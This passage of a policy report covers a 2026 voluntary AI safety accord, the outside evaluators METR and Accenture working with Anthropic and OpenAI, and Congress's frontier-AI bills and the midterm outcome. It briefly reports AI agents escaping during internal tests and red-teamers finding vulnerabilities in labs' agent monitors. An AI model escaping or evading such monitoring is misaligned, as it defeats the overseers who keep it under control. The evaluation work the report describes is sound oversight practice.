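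The government promised nothing in return and assigned no agency to check compliance. The accord has no deadline or penalty, though a company that falsely told customers it had an independent auditor could still face a deception case. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. He neither threatened legislation nor offered to hold off on it. The companies accept that it "may make sense" over time to turn the steps into law, but say they are committed to them regardless.

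The accord omits Amodei's main proposal, which the heads or founders of four signing companies had endorsed 17 days earlier. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president.

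### How the accord compares with the 2023 commitments

Five of the six companies, all but xAI, had already signed the 2023 White House commitments. The table compares the two texts.

| | Commitments of 2023 | Accord of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7 at first, eventually 16 | 6 |
| Testing | Red-team major new models | Monitor models during training and deployment |
| Outsiders | Independent experts join the red-teaming | An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls |
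| Sharing information | With other companies and governments, through a forum | Regular meetings among the companies |
| Security of model weights | Limited access, secure storage, watch for insider threats | Not mentioned |
| Outside reports of flaws | Bounties, contests or prizes | Not mentioned |
| Labelling AI content | Watermarks or records of origin, and a detection tool | Not mentioned |
| Public reports | For each significant new model | None; findings go to a board committee |
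| Research on societal risks | Promised in general terms | Not mentioned |
| Society's greatest challenges | Promised in general terms | Not mentioned |
| Responsibility within the company | Empower trust and safety teams | An internal checking team and a board committee |
| Future law | The administration calls the promises "only a first step" | Law "may make sense" over time |
| Duration | Until regulations cover substantially the same issues | No end date, whether or not a law requires the steps |

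The accord improves on the 2023 text by covering training, when a model can already do damage. The summer's agents escaped during internal tests, while the 2023 commitments mostly concerned what a company does before or when it releases a model. The accord also makes particular people responsible, so an outsider can ask a company which directors sit on the committee and who the auditor is. Many of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored lacked internal audit, so the second layer probably requires some signers to create something new.

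The accord is weaker on openness. The companies do not promise to publish any of the auditor's findings, and each chooses its own auditor. A company could comply with every layer of the accord and still score close to zero under Wang and colleagues' method, which gave points only for what companies disclosed.

### Anthropic brings in Accenture and METR

Anthropic was the first to act on outside evaluators, announcing a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on 18 September, 11 days before the accord. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will evaluate and red-team models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

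Anthropic acknowledged in the announcement that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. Funding can affect what evaluators report. Accenture, for example, earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so it has a reason to avoid publishing findings that would discourage them from using it.

The second arrangement gives deeper access to a more independent body. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a six-member team from METR access similar to an employee's. The team works on company hardware in Anthropic's offices. The team's access to tools and systems is almost the same as that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

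Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists the biosecurity group SecureBio as an evaluator and mentions early talks with Hugging Face. One of Anthropic's conditions for independence is that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

METR's earlier work for Anthropic was much more limited. When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 before its launch on 1 September, it worked mainly from information supplied by Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR could also run its own tests on the model for ten working days. METR was not paid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

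According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), METR publishes its own results under the new terms, and Anthropic cannot veto them. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic can therefore remove much of the evidence for a conclusion that it cannot stop METR from publishing.

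Anthropic used its right to redact any non-public information, and heavily redacted METR's November assessment of AI research at the company. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions and disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted material. The assessment included a table of the evidence METR could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

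Earlier in the year, METR had run a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. By November, METR had more access at Anthropic but could publish less of the most important evidence. Deeper access may often have this effect, because an evaluator who learns a lab's research secrets cannot publish them. The public then has to trust METR's judgement, which is still better than trusting Anthropic's.

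### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI signed up four outside assessors. This may fall short of what Altman pledged, depending on which promise it is measured against.

The accord is the easiest to satisfy, since it requires only one independent auditor or evaluator. Amodei's essay, which Altman endorsed, sets a higher standard. For OpenAI to meet it, assessors would need to use the company's internal systems, speak to its staff and publish without its approval. They would also need to see enough of one another's work to ensure that no important risk went unexamined. Four assessors would not be enough if each received only a few documents and a test version of a model, as METR did for Mythos 5.1.

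Altman set another standard when he agreed that labs needed to pace the frontier. Hiring assessors does not slow development, though they could help verify a slower schedule if OpenAI adopted one. The critics are right on this point, and the same criticism applies to Anthropic.

OpenAI let outsiders work inside the company before it had signed the four assessors. METR reported on 22 October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, and had discovered several new vulnerabilities. The accord's third layer describes this kind of check.

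### Whether METR can act as a check

The six METR employees have to assess a company whose models and internal systems change every few weeks. METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so money is probably not the main constraint. Suitable people are harder to find. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, said that access matters, but so do evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests.

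METR wrote in an older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. It now has much better access, but six people still cannot inspect everything Anthropic does, so a risk that METR does not mention may still exist.

Admitting outside evaluators also creates a security risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. Having evaluators work on Anthropic's hardware should make a similar attack less likely to expose the company's secrets.

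The complaint that METR is too close to Anthropic rests partly on personal and financial ties. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center and became a separate organisation in 2023. The center received about $1.5 million in grants that Open Philanthropy, a large funder, recommended in 2022. Holden Karnofsky, who jointly led Open Philanthropy at the time, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. He later joined Anthropic and led the rewrite of its safety policy.

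METR's published work is better evidence of its independence than these old ties are of bias. In March 2026, it reported that a staff member had found several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents. Its reviews of Anthropic's risk report that autumn were also critical. An evaluator trying to please Anthropic would have had little reason to publish these criticisms.

METR's dependence on Anthropic for access is a more serious problem. Anthropic chooses its evaluators and can decide what they may reveal. METR is the kind of informed outsider that King and Lenox had in mind, but it cannot fine Anthropic or delay a model. Unlike the nuclear industry's safety institute, it also has no regulator to back it.

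### Has any company slowed down?

The companies have not agreed on what slowing down would mean. A lab could train smaller models, train them less often, use less AI in its own research or wait longer before each release. Each choice affects different risks, and a lab could slow down in one of these ways while speeding up in another.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* treats several such measures as imperfect substitutes for the real aim of reducing risk. It favours a maximum level of risk enforced by outside assessors, though this would take longer to prepare. For example, a company might have to keep the existential risk it incurs below 1% per month.

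That figure is less strict than it sounds. A company that stayed just under 1% every month would run a risk of about 11% over a year. If five labs did the same and their risks were independent, their combined risk over the year would be about 45%.

The limit would also be difficult to enforce. AI Futures Project acknowledges that assessors would have to recognise when a company was using AI to automate AI research. METR and Anthropic have already disagreed about whether models had crossed Anthropic's own threshold for such research, so assessors are far from able to tell a monthly risk of 0.9% from one of 1.1%.

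Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models ten days after Amodei's essay. On the day of the accord, OpenAI presented products designed to make AI more persistent, capable and independent, according to Basu. The companies had probably finished training these models before 12 September, so the releases are only weak evidence of what they decided afterwards. But the releases do show that the companies were unwilling to hold back finished products.

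*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports that, in METR's tests of public models, the abilities that matter for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. This is the area where the July letter's signers most wanted the option to slow down.

The tests cannot rule out a slowdown inside the labs, since a decision made in September might take months to affect publicly available models. But no company appears to have identified a training run or release that it delayed because of the September pledges. If the models' abilities are becoming harder to measure, later claims of a slowdown will be harder to check.

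### The sceptics and their critics

On the night Amodei published his essay, Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow frontier AI development without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, it would show that the essay was an election-season trick or "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to obtain rules that favour the companies writing them.

The companies have not passed that test so far, but they could be failing it either because they are insincere or because of the problem described in the July letter. For now, a lab that would slow down only if its rivals did too behaves the same as one that never intended to slow down. The letter is also some evidence that this is not purely marketing, because the 267 people who had signed anonymously by late July gained no public credit, though they may still own shares in companies that would benefit from favourable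 rules.

Sacks has a better argument about cost. Anthropic expects to invest an average of at least $200 million a year through its Accenture partnership. If a law required every lab to spend that much, the cost would equal 40% of annual revenue for a lab earning $500 million, the level at which California's main duties begin. OpenAI and Google could afford it far more easily. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by scaling the requirement to a company's size or by having a public body pay for the evaluators.

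The objection about China applies much less to outside evaluation than to slowing down, because evaluation need not delay a model by much. Berkowitz found no sign that Chinese labs were reconsidering in a similar way. Amodei largely accepts the objection, so he limited his proposed slowdown to the size of the American lead. IFP recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify that both sides follow them. Without an agreement of this kind, American labs could gain months at most.

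Sceptics can also point to Anthropic's leaked prospectus. Basu reports that it set out a path to a value of more than $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning may partly be legal caution, because shareholders can sue a company that hides a serious risk. It may also help sell the shares, because investors can infer from it how powerful the company expects its technology to become.

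OpenAI gave up a stock market listing in 2026, and Altman said the reason was the need to make confident decisions about safety. But the company was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, and that much money can pay for far more computing power. Anthropic went ahead with its listing in November, so it now has public shareholders who could lose money if it slows down and its competitors do not.

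## Threats and bills in the US Congress, 2023 to 2026

By September 2026, when the leaders of the largest labs called for slower development, members of Congress had been promising to regulate AI for more than three years. They had held hearings and introduced dozens of bills but passed no law on how companies develop frontier models. The elections that November made such a law more likely.

### The 2023 hearing and Schumer's forums

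On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican. Blumenthal said Congress had failed to act in time on social media and had to do better with AI. Altman suggested independent audits and safety tests of, for example, whether a model could copy itself. He also proposed a federal agency that would license models above a certain capability level and could revoke the licences, but no American legislature has since required such a licence.

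Blumenthal and Hawley adopted much of this in a framework they published that September. Under it, an independent body would license the developers of the most sophisticated general-purpose models, and people harmed by AI could sue the companies responsible. But the framework was a short outline, and the senators did not turn it into a comprehensive bill.

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed forums between September and December 2023 so that senators could learn about AI before they wrote laws. At the first, he asked the executives and other guests whether government should have a role in regulating AI, and they all raised their hands. He did not specify a rule, so agreeing did not commit them to supporting one.

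In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published a roadmap that called for at least $32 billion in AI spending and left the lawmaking to Senate committees. There was little follow-up, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). A year later Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. He no longer supported the kind of licensing system he had proposed in 2023, and Congress had made no progress towards one.

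### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power

On 5 July 2023, 16 days before the White House commitments, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date to this work. The promise was more specific than anything in the White House text, but only OpenAI knew how much computing power it had and who was using it.

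The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that the company had put products ahead of safety. Fortune reported that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests and had never given the team close to 20%.

On 22 July 2024, Senators Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch, Mark Warner and Angus King wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI would honour the 20% promise, how it treated employees who raised concerns, and whether it would let the government test its next major model before release. They requested answers by 13 August but mentioned no consequence if the company refused or had broken its promise.

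OpenAI replied that it had committed at least 20% of its computing resources to safety over several years, and that it had always meant this to cover safety work across the whole company. This differed from its original promise. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and 1,000 units a few years later, the original wording would commit 20 units, or 2% of the new total, to research on controlling very advanced AI. The later wording might commit 200 units, but OpenAI could count a much wider range of work as safety work, perhaps including the filters on its commercial products.

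OpenAI does not appear to have published figures that would show whether it kept either version. The senators' letter could not compel an answer. A committee could have subpoenaed the records, but none seems to have. Soon after the letter, Altman said that OpenAI was working with the US AI Safety Institute on early access to its next model, and the two signed an agreement that August. The letter may have sped up the agreement, although the institute was negotiating with Anthropic at the same time.

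### The AI laws that Congress did pass

The best-known AI statute of this period is the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Congress has also included rules on the military's use of AI in its annual defence acts.

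None of these laws requires a frontier lab to test a model, publish a safety framework or report an incident. The government's strongest action against a lab, the June 2026 order to Anthropic, relied on a 2018 export law.

Warner told the Associated Press in September 2026, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Rick Scott, a Republican senator from Florida, pointed out that Congress had not even passed a budget and asked why anyone expected it to manage AI.

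### Attempts to stop the states from regulating

Congress came closer to blocking state AI laws than to passing an AI law of its own. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed that companies work voluntarily with the federal government in exchange for relief from state AI laws. That May the House passed a budget bill containing a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws that regulate AI. The ban would have applied to California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed that September. Senate Republicans tried to save the ban by tying it to federal broadband money, but a last-minute compromise on a shorter ban collapsed.

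On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Opposition to the ban was weaker than the margin suggests, because even supporters such as Ted Cruz voted to remove it after the compromise failed. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

Republicans tried again that November, hoping to attach a ban to the annual defence bill (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but Congress left it out. On 11 December, Trump signed an order telling the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered burdensome. States with such laws could lose some broadband funding. He also asked his advisers to draft a national law that would preempt state ones. The order could not cancel a state law by itself, since that takes a court ruling or an act of Congress.

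In June 2026 two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a draft bill that would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In exchange, it would have stopped states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

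Obernolte introduced a stand-alone version, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Its requirements vary with the size of the developer and include model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). California, New York and Illinois between them already require close to the same things, so the country as a whole would gain and those three states would lose little at first. But for three years no state could respond to a new danger with a stricter law on AI development. California, for example, probably could not pass the testing and training rules that OpenAI asked it to adopt in August.

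### September 2026

Jacob Coxon's public warning on 8 September, after he resigned from Anthropic, set off the most intense pressure on Congress so far. The next day Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican representative from Florida, called for a special session on AI. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action. But the House had only four working days left before the election. *Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026) reports that 107 House Democrats had by 17 September asked the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, to cancel the recess and hold votes on AI safeguards.

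Johnson refused. On 13 September, the day after Amodei published his essay on pacing, Johnson told CNN that Congress should resist imposing an emergency moratorium and that AI companies could halt their work whenever they liked. He told NBC that he would recall the House "if we had a solution". *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026) reports his view that the companies disagreed about what the guardrails should be and that Congress knew less about the technology than they did. Two days later he said of the labs, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate."

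The Democratic leader in the House, Hakeem Jeffries, wanted "decisive action now" to slow AI development, and noted that the chief executives had themselves called for a slowdown. But Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that neither party had united behind a plan.

Trump opposed any new law. On 14 September he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and that the government already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. The June order to Anthropic gives some support to his claim about existing power, but a president who thinks the danger is a hoax may not use that power.

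Senate Republican leaders were less dismissive but acted no faster. John Thune, the majority leader, was working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar but did not know whether it would gain support. His deputy, John Barrasso, saw no proposal ready for a vote. In the House, 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

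In late September, the only action Congress could plausibly take before the election was a weak measure on AI's electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). On 29 September, Johnson stood beside Trump and the executives who had come to the White House to sign the accord on super intelligence. He promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

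### Who threatened whom

No member of Congress appears to have explicitly told the labs to meet a condition by a deadline or be regulated by law. The statements below come closest.

| Speaker and date | Addressed to | Request or condition | Stated consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schatz and four other senators, 22 July 2024 | OpenAI | Answer questions on safety promises by 13 August | None |
| Johnson, 15 September 2026 | AI leaders | Attend a meeting at the White House | None |
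| Tillis, 15 September 2026 | The AI industry | Work out how to regulate itself | Congress could "codify some" of the industry's rules |
| Hawley and Blumenthal, 15 September 2026 | Leaders of Congress | Hold a vote on their bill | None |
| Senator John Hickenlooper, 19 November 2026 | Candidates for Senate majority leader | Have a "day-one plan" for regulating AI | None stated |

Under Tillis's proposal, the more the industry regulated itself, the more Congress would have to write into law. The usual threat is to regulate if companies do not keep their commitments. Tillis's approach could suit a lab that wants its competitors to follow the same rules, but it gives other labs a reason to promise little.

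Canada's ministers could give OpenAI an ultimatum because their party governed. An American senator who issued one in September 2026 would have needed a president who called the problem a hoax to sign the bill. Members of Congress who wanted a law therefore pressed their own leaders. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes the letter in which Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". They were therefore not offering to drop their bill if the labs evaluated themselves better.

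Individual members can still put some pressure on companies without passing a bill. Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI that month over the attack on Hugging Face, and an investigation can expose documents that a company would rather keep private.

### The main bills

By mid-September, members had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Four of them cover most of the range of proposals for frontier models. None had become law by early December.

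| Bill | What it would require | Introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal (Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act) | Developers take part in an Energy Department programme that tests advanced AI for risks such as loss of control | September 2025 |
| Lieu-Moran | Powerful models have a "kill switch", and the Department of Homeland Security can order a shutdown | By September 2026 |
| Obernolte-Trahan (FRONTIER Act) | Large developers publish safety frameworks, undergo audits and report incidents; states may not regulate AI development for three years | July 2026 |
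| Sanders-Casar (Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act) | A permanent ban on superintelligence, a pause on advanced AI and a new cabinet department to police the industry | September 2026 |

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would make compulsory the testing that CAISI now does by agreement. A developer that deployed an advanced model without complying would owe at least $1 million a day, whereas SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Hawley said he was glad the administration was already doing some testing informally and wanted "a little more process around it", according to Roll Call. His description understates the change the bill would make, because a lab can currently decline to be tested.

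A proposal by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require a way for a human to shut down an AI system. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue". A kill switch is easy to explain to voters, but it works only if someone notices the problem in time. California alleges that OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack from Hugging Face. A switch also cannot stop a copy of the model running on someone else's computers, a particular problem for models whose weights anyone can download.

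On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban AI "superintelligence" (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The main difficulty is defining what it bans. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the bill also lists "precursor" traits that would make a system illegal. The libertarian magazine Reason objected in November that the list would criminalise AI already in use. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Lawmakers would have to define recursive self-improvement too, and METR and Anthropic have already disagreed about how close Anthropic's models are to it.

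Preemption divides lawmakers more than any safety requirement does. Hashim and Irwin (2026) explain in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that many Democrats consider the FRONTIER Act unacceptable because of preemption. Party leaders also resented that Trahan had not consulted them. Maria Cantwell, who is due to chair the Senate Commerce Committee in January, published a framework in October that called for "constant oversight" of frontier models and did not discuss preemption. Adam Thierer, a critic of AI regulation, replied that no national framework would pass unless she was willing to preempt state laws on frontier models.

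In a compromise, Democrats would give up the power to strengthen the laws they already have in three large states. Republicans who want to spare companies from state rules would gain little from a federal law that only added another set of rules.

### What the elections changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. Early results show that they flipped at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). They take control in January 2027.

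The morning after the midterm elections, Hashim (2026) estimated in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Democrats could have 56 of the 100 Senate seats and as many as 261 of the 435 House seats. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republican votes. Hashim expected Congress to pass a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027, with compulsory testing, government approval for the most powerful models and narrower preemption of state laws.

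Trump could veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. With 56 and 261 seats, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. That is much harder than finding four senators, especially if Trump asks his party to oppose the bill. Democrats could instead attach AI rules to a defence or spending bill that he wants to sign, as Republicans tried with preemption.

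Hashim thinks Trump might sign an AI bill anyway, because Trump hates losing and because companies will soften their opposition as they prepare for a possible Democratic president in 2028, though he admits that nothing about Trump is certain. Since the accord, Trump has preferred to act through the executive branch. In October the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence. The force commissioned a report on AI risks and began work on ways to report incidents. If it produces results, Trump can argue that no law is needed.

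Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the vote, according to Smith (2026) in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*. Investors seem to have taken the prospect of regulation seriously. But voters had also passed more than 30 local measures to restrict data centres, and these may have worried shareholders more than a frontier safety bill that had not yet been written.

### Industry money and safety money

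In 2025 the AI industry looked likely to frighten politicians away from regulation. Its main super PAC, Leading the Future, started with more than $100 million, including $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants a single federal law that overrides state AI laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side, Public First Action.

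AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million by election day, with $27.9 million from the industry side and $44.4 million from groups that favour safety rules or oppose the power of technology companies, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). Leading the Future reported no new donations in the quarter before the election, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). It lost in South Carolina, the only competitive race it entered.

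The safety groups probably had less influence than these results suggest. Tomorrow Together won all six races it spent money on, but Democrats won almost everywhere that year, so a group that backed them would have done well even with no influence. In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #85*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, that more voters cited other matters, such as the cost of living, and that AI's effect on the congressional results is unclear.

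Members of Congress who saw the industry's best-funded group fail have less reason to fear voting for a safety bill. The industry could still recover, since Leading the Future had raised far more than the industry side spent, and 2028 is a presidential election year.

### Plans for 2027

On 19 November, Senator Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote about AI to Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, the two candidates to lead the Senate. He asked for strong third-party evaluation, protection against cyber and biological risks, and clear rules to hold companies accountable (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He also wanted the Senate to consider banning recursive self-improvement. Because Hickenlooper also wants to promote competition and open-source AI, his support suggests that the idea of a ban has spread beyond Sanders and Casar.

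Van Hollen replied with a plan to pass bipartisan bills that would require independent evaluation of the leading AI companies and make developers liable for the risks they create, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026). The six companies promised independent evaluation in the September accord, but the plan would make it compulsory and would presumably stop each company from choosing how much its evaluators see.

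Several members also want a new committee. Hickenlooper suggested a select committee in the Senate, and Van Hollen a joint committee of both chambers. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Senator Elissa Slotkin's model is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, formed in 1946. A specialist committee could keep up with the technology better than members who deal with AI only occasionally, but it could also become a reason to wait. Schumer's forums educated senators for months and led to a roadmap with little follow-up. One senior House Democrat told Axios anonymously that it would be a waste for their own staff to learn extensively about AI when a select committee could do the work.

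In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), Trahan says that voters backed guardrails and that her party cannot put them off until 2028. The new majority has only a short time to act, because many members will be thinking about the presidential election by the end of 2027.

### What the threat is worth to a lab

By September 2026, Johnson and Trump had made clear that no federal law was coming, whatever the labs did. In terms of the earlier inequality, voluntary safety measures were therefore worth almost nothing to a lab as a way to avoid one. The labs' promises that month need another explanation, such as concern about the risks or fear of the Congress that voters were about to elect.

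The chance of a law rose after the election, but companies' incentive to act voluntarily did not necessarily rise with it. None of the Democratic plans includes an offer to hold off if companies behave well. Suppose a federal law would cost a lab $100 million. Before the election, the lab put the chance of the law at 10% and thought voluntary measures could lower it to 5%. Afterwards, it puts the chance at 50% and thinks voluntary measures could lower it to 45%. In both cases, the measures reduce the lab's expected cost by $5 million.

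Lobbying over the content of the law is now worth much more. Persuading Congress to make the law a fifth cheaper to comply with would have saved the same lab an expected $2 million before the election, and would save it $10 million after. Preemption could be worth even more, because a lab that expects to follow separate rules in a growing number of states might be better off under a federal law that replaced them, even a fairly strict one.

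The threat of regulation can also lead labs to act early, without a deal with lawmakers. Nuala O'Connor, a specialist in technology governance, told Newsweek that AI leaders should expect some action from Congress and build up their internal controls now. A lab that already works with METR or Accenture can point to that arrangement as the model for the law.

Amodei said the next few months would be an intense time for AI legislation and that he would push for strong guardrails. Thomas Massie, a departing Republican representative, answered that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and fund the politicians who vote on them. He doubted that Congress would "bite the hand that feeds it". The industry's main group spent heavily and lost in November, which weakens his argument about money. His complaint about who writes the rules is harder to dismiss, because the labs have most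 of the expertise Congress would need to write a testing law.
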